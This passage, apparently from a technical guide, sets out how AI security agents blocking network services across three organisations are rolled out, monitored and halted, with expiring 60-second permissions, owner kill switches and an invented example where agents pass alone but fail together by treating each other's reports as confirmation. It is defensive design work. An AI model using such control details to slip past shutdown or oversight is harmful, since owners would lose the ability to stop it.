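| Staff catch over 90% of wrong proposals | Advice only, with planted errors | 40 nodes, three teams | 60 planted errors | At most 1 missed | Pause if proposals wait over 15 minutes |
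| Under 1 harmful block per 100 node-days | Agents act, shared list off | 6 nodes, two per owner | 60 days | None | Return to advice after 1 harmful block |
| Under 1 harmful block per 10 days in the whole network | Agents act, shared list on | 20 nodes for 30 days, then 40 | 30 days at 40 nodes | None | Return to advice after 1 harmful block |

How to count runs depends on the claim. The 60 joint exercises produce 2,400 verdicts from individual agents. With a correlation of 0.2, these give about as much information about the agents' accuracy as 273 independent verdicts. For the claim about the shared list, they count as only 60 runs, because each exercise gives one result, which is whether the harmless service was put on the list.

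Any one of the three owners can stop the deployment, but all three must agree to restart it. To make this work during a network fault, each agent holds a permission to act that expires after 60 seconds unless all three owners renew it. An agent that loses contact can then only give advice. However, this means an attacker who cuts a link also stops the agents behind it from acting, so the system should alert staff as soon as a link is lost, and existing blocks should run for their full hour.

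Owners announce changes to models, prompts or thresholds two weeks ahead. The changed agents return to shadow mode until they pass the single-node tests and a new set of joint exercises. If a security fix cannot wait, the owner installs it immediately and limits the agents to giving advice in the meantime.

### Results that pass alone and fail together

The following results are invented. The harmless services in the joint exercises are of the same kinds as those in the single-node tests.

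| Check | Pass mark | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, each node alone | At most 1 in 100 | 0 or 1 at every node | Pass |
| Wrong blocks, each node alone | At most 10 in 1,000 | 5 on average, 10 at the worst node | Pass |
| Harmless service on the shared list, all nodes together | At most 1 in 60 | 15 in 60 | Fail |

If the agents erred independently, each with a 0.5% chance of a wrong report, two organisations would report the same harmless service in about 1.1% of exercises. The measured rate is 25%, so the generalisation gap is about 24 percentage points.

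Shared blind spots cannot explain a gap this large. If each of the 40 agents is wrong 0.5% of the time, they send an average of 0.2 wrong reports per exercise. A failure takes at least two wrong reports, so no more than 10% of exercises should fail, or about six in 60, even if the agents' mistakes coincide as badly as possible. The agents must therefore be making mistakes more often when they run together than they did when tested alone.

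The tester replays the saved traffic from all 15 failures. In 12 of them, the second organisation's agent blocks the service only when the replay includes the first organisation's report. These agents have been treating another organisation's report as evidence, and the controller has been counting the resulting agreement as independent confirmation. The other three failures may come from a shared blind spot.

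The tester should conclude that the single-node results still hold for agents working alone, but that the shared list is not ready for live use. More single-node trials would not change this. The owners could make each agent commit to a verdict before it reads reports from other organisations, and then run 60 new exercises. They should also repeat the joint exercises with real attacks, because an agent that ignores its neighbours may miss an attack that a warning would have helped it catch. Until then, the agents can begin shadow mode with messages between them switched off, as they were in the single-node tests.
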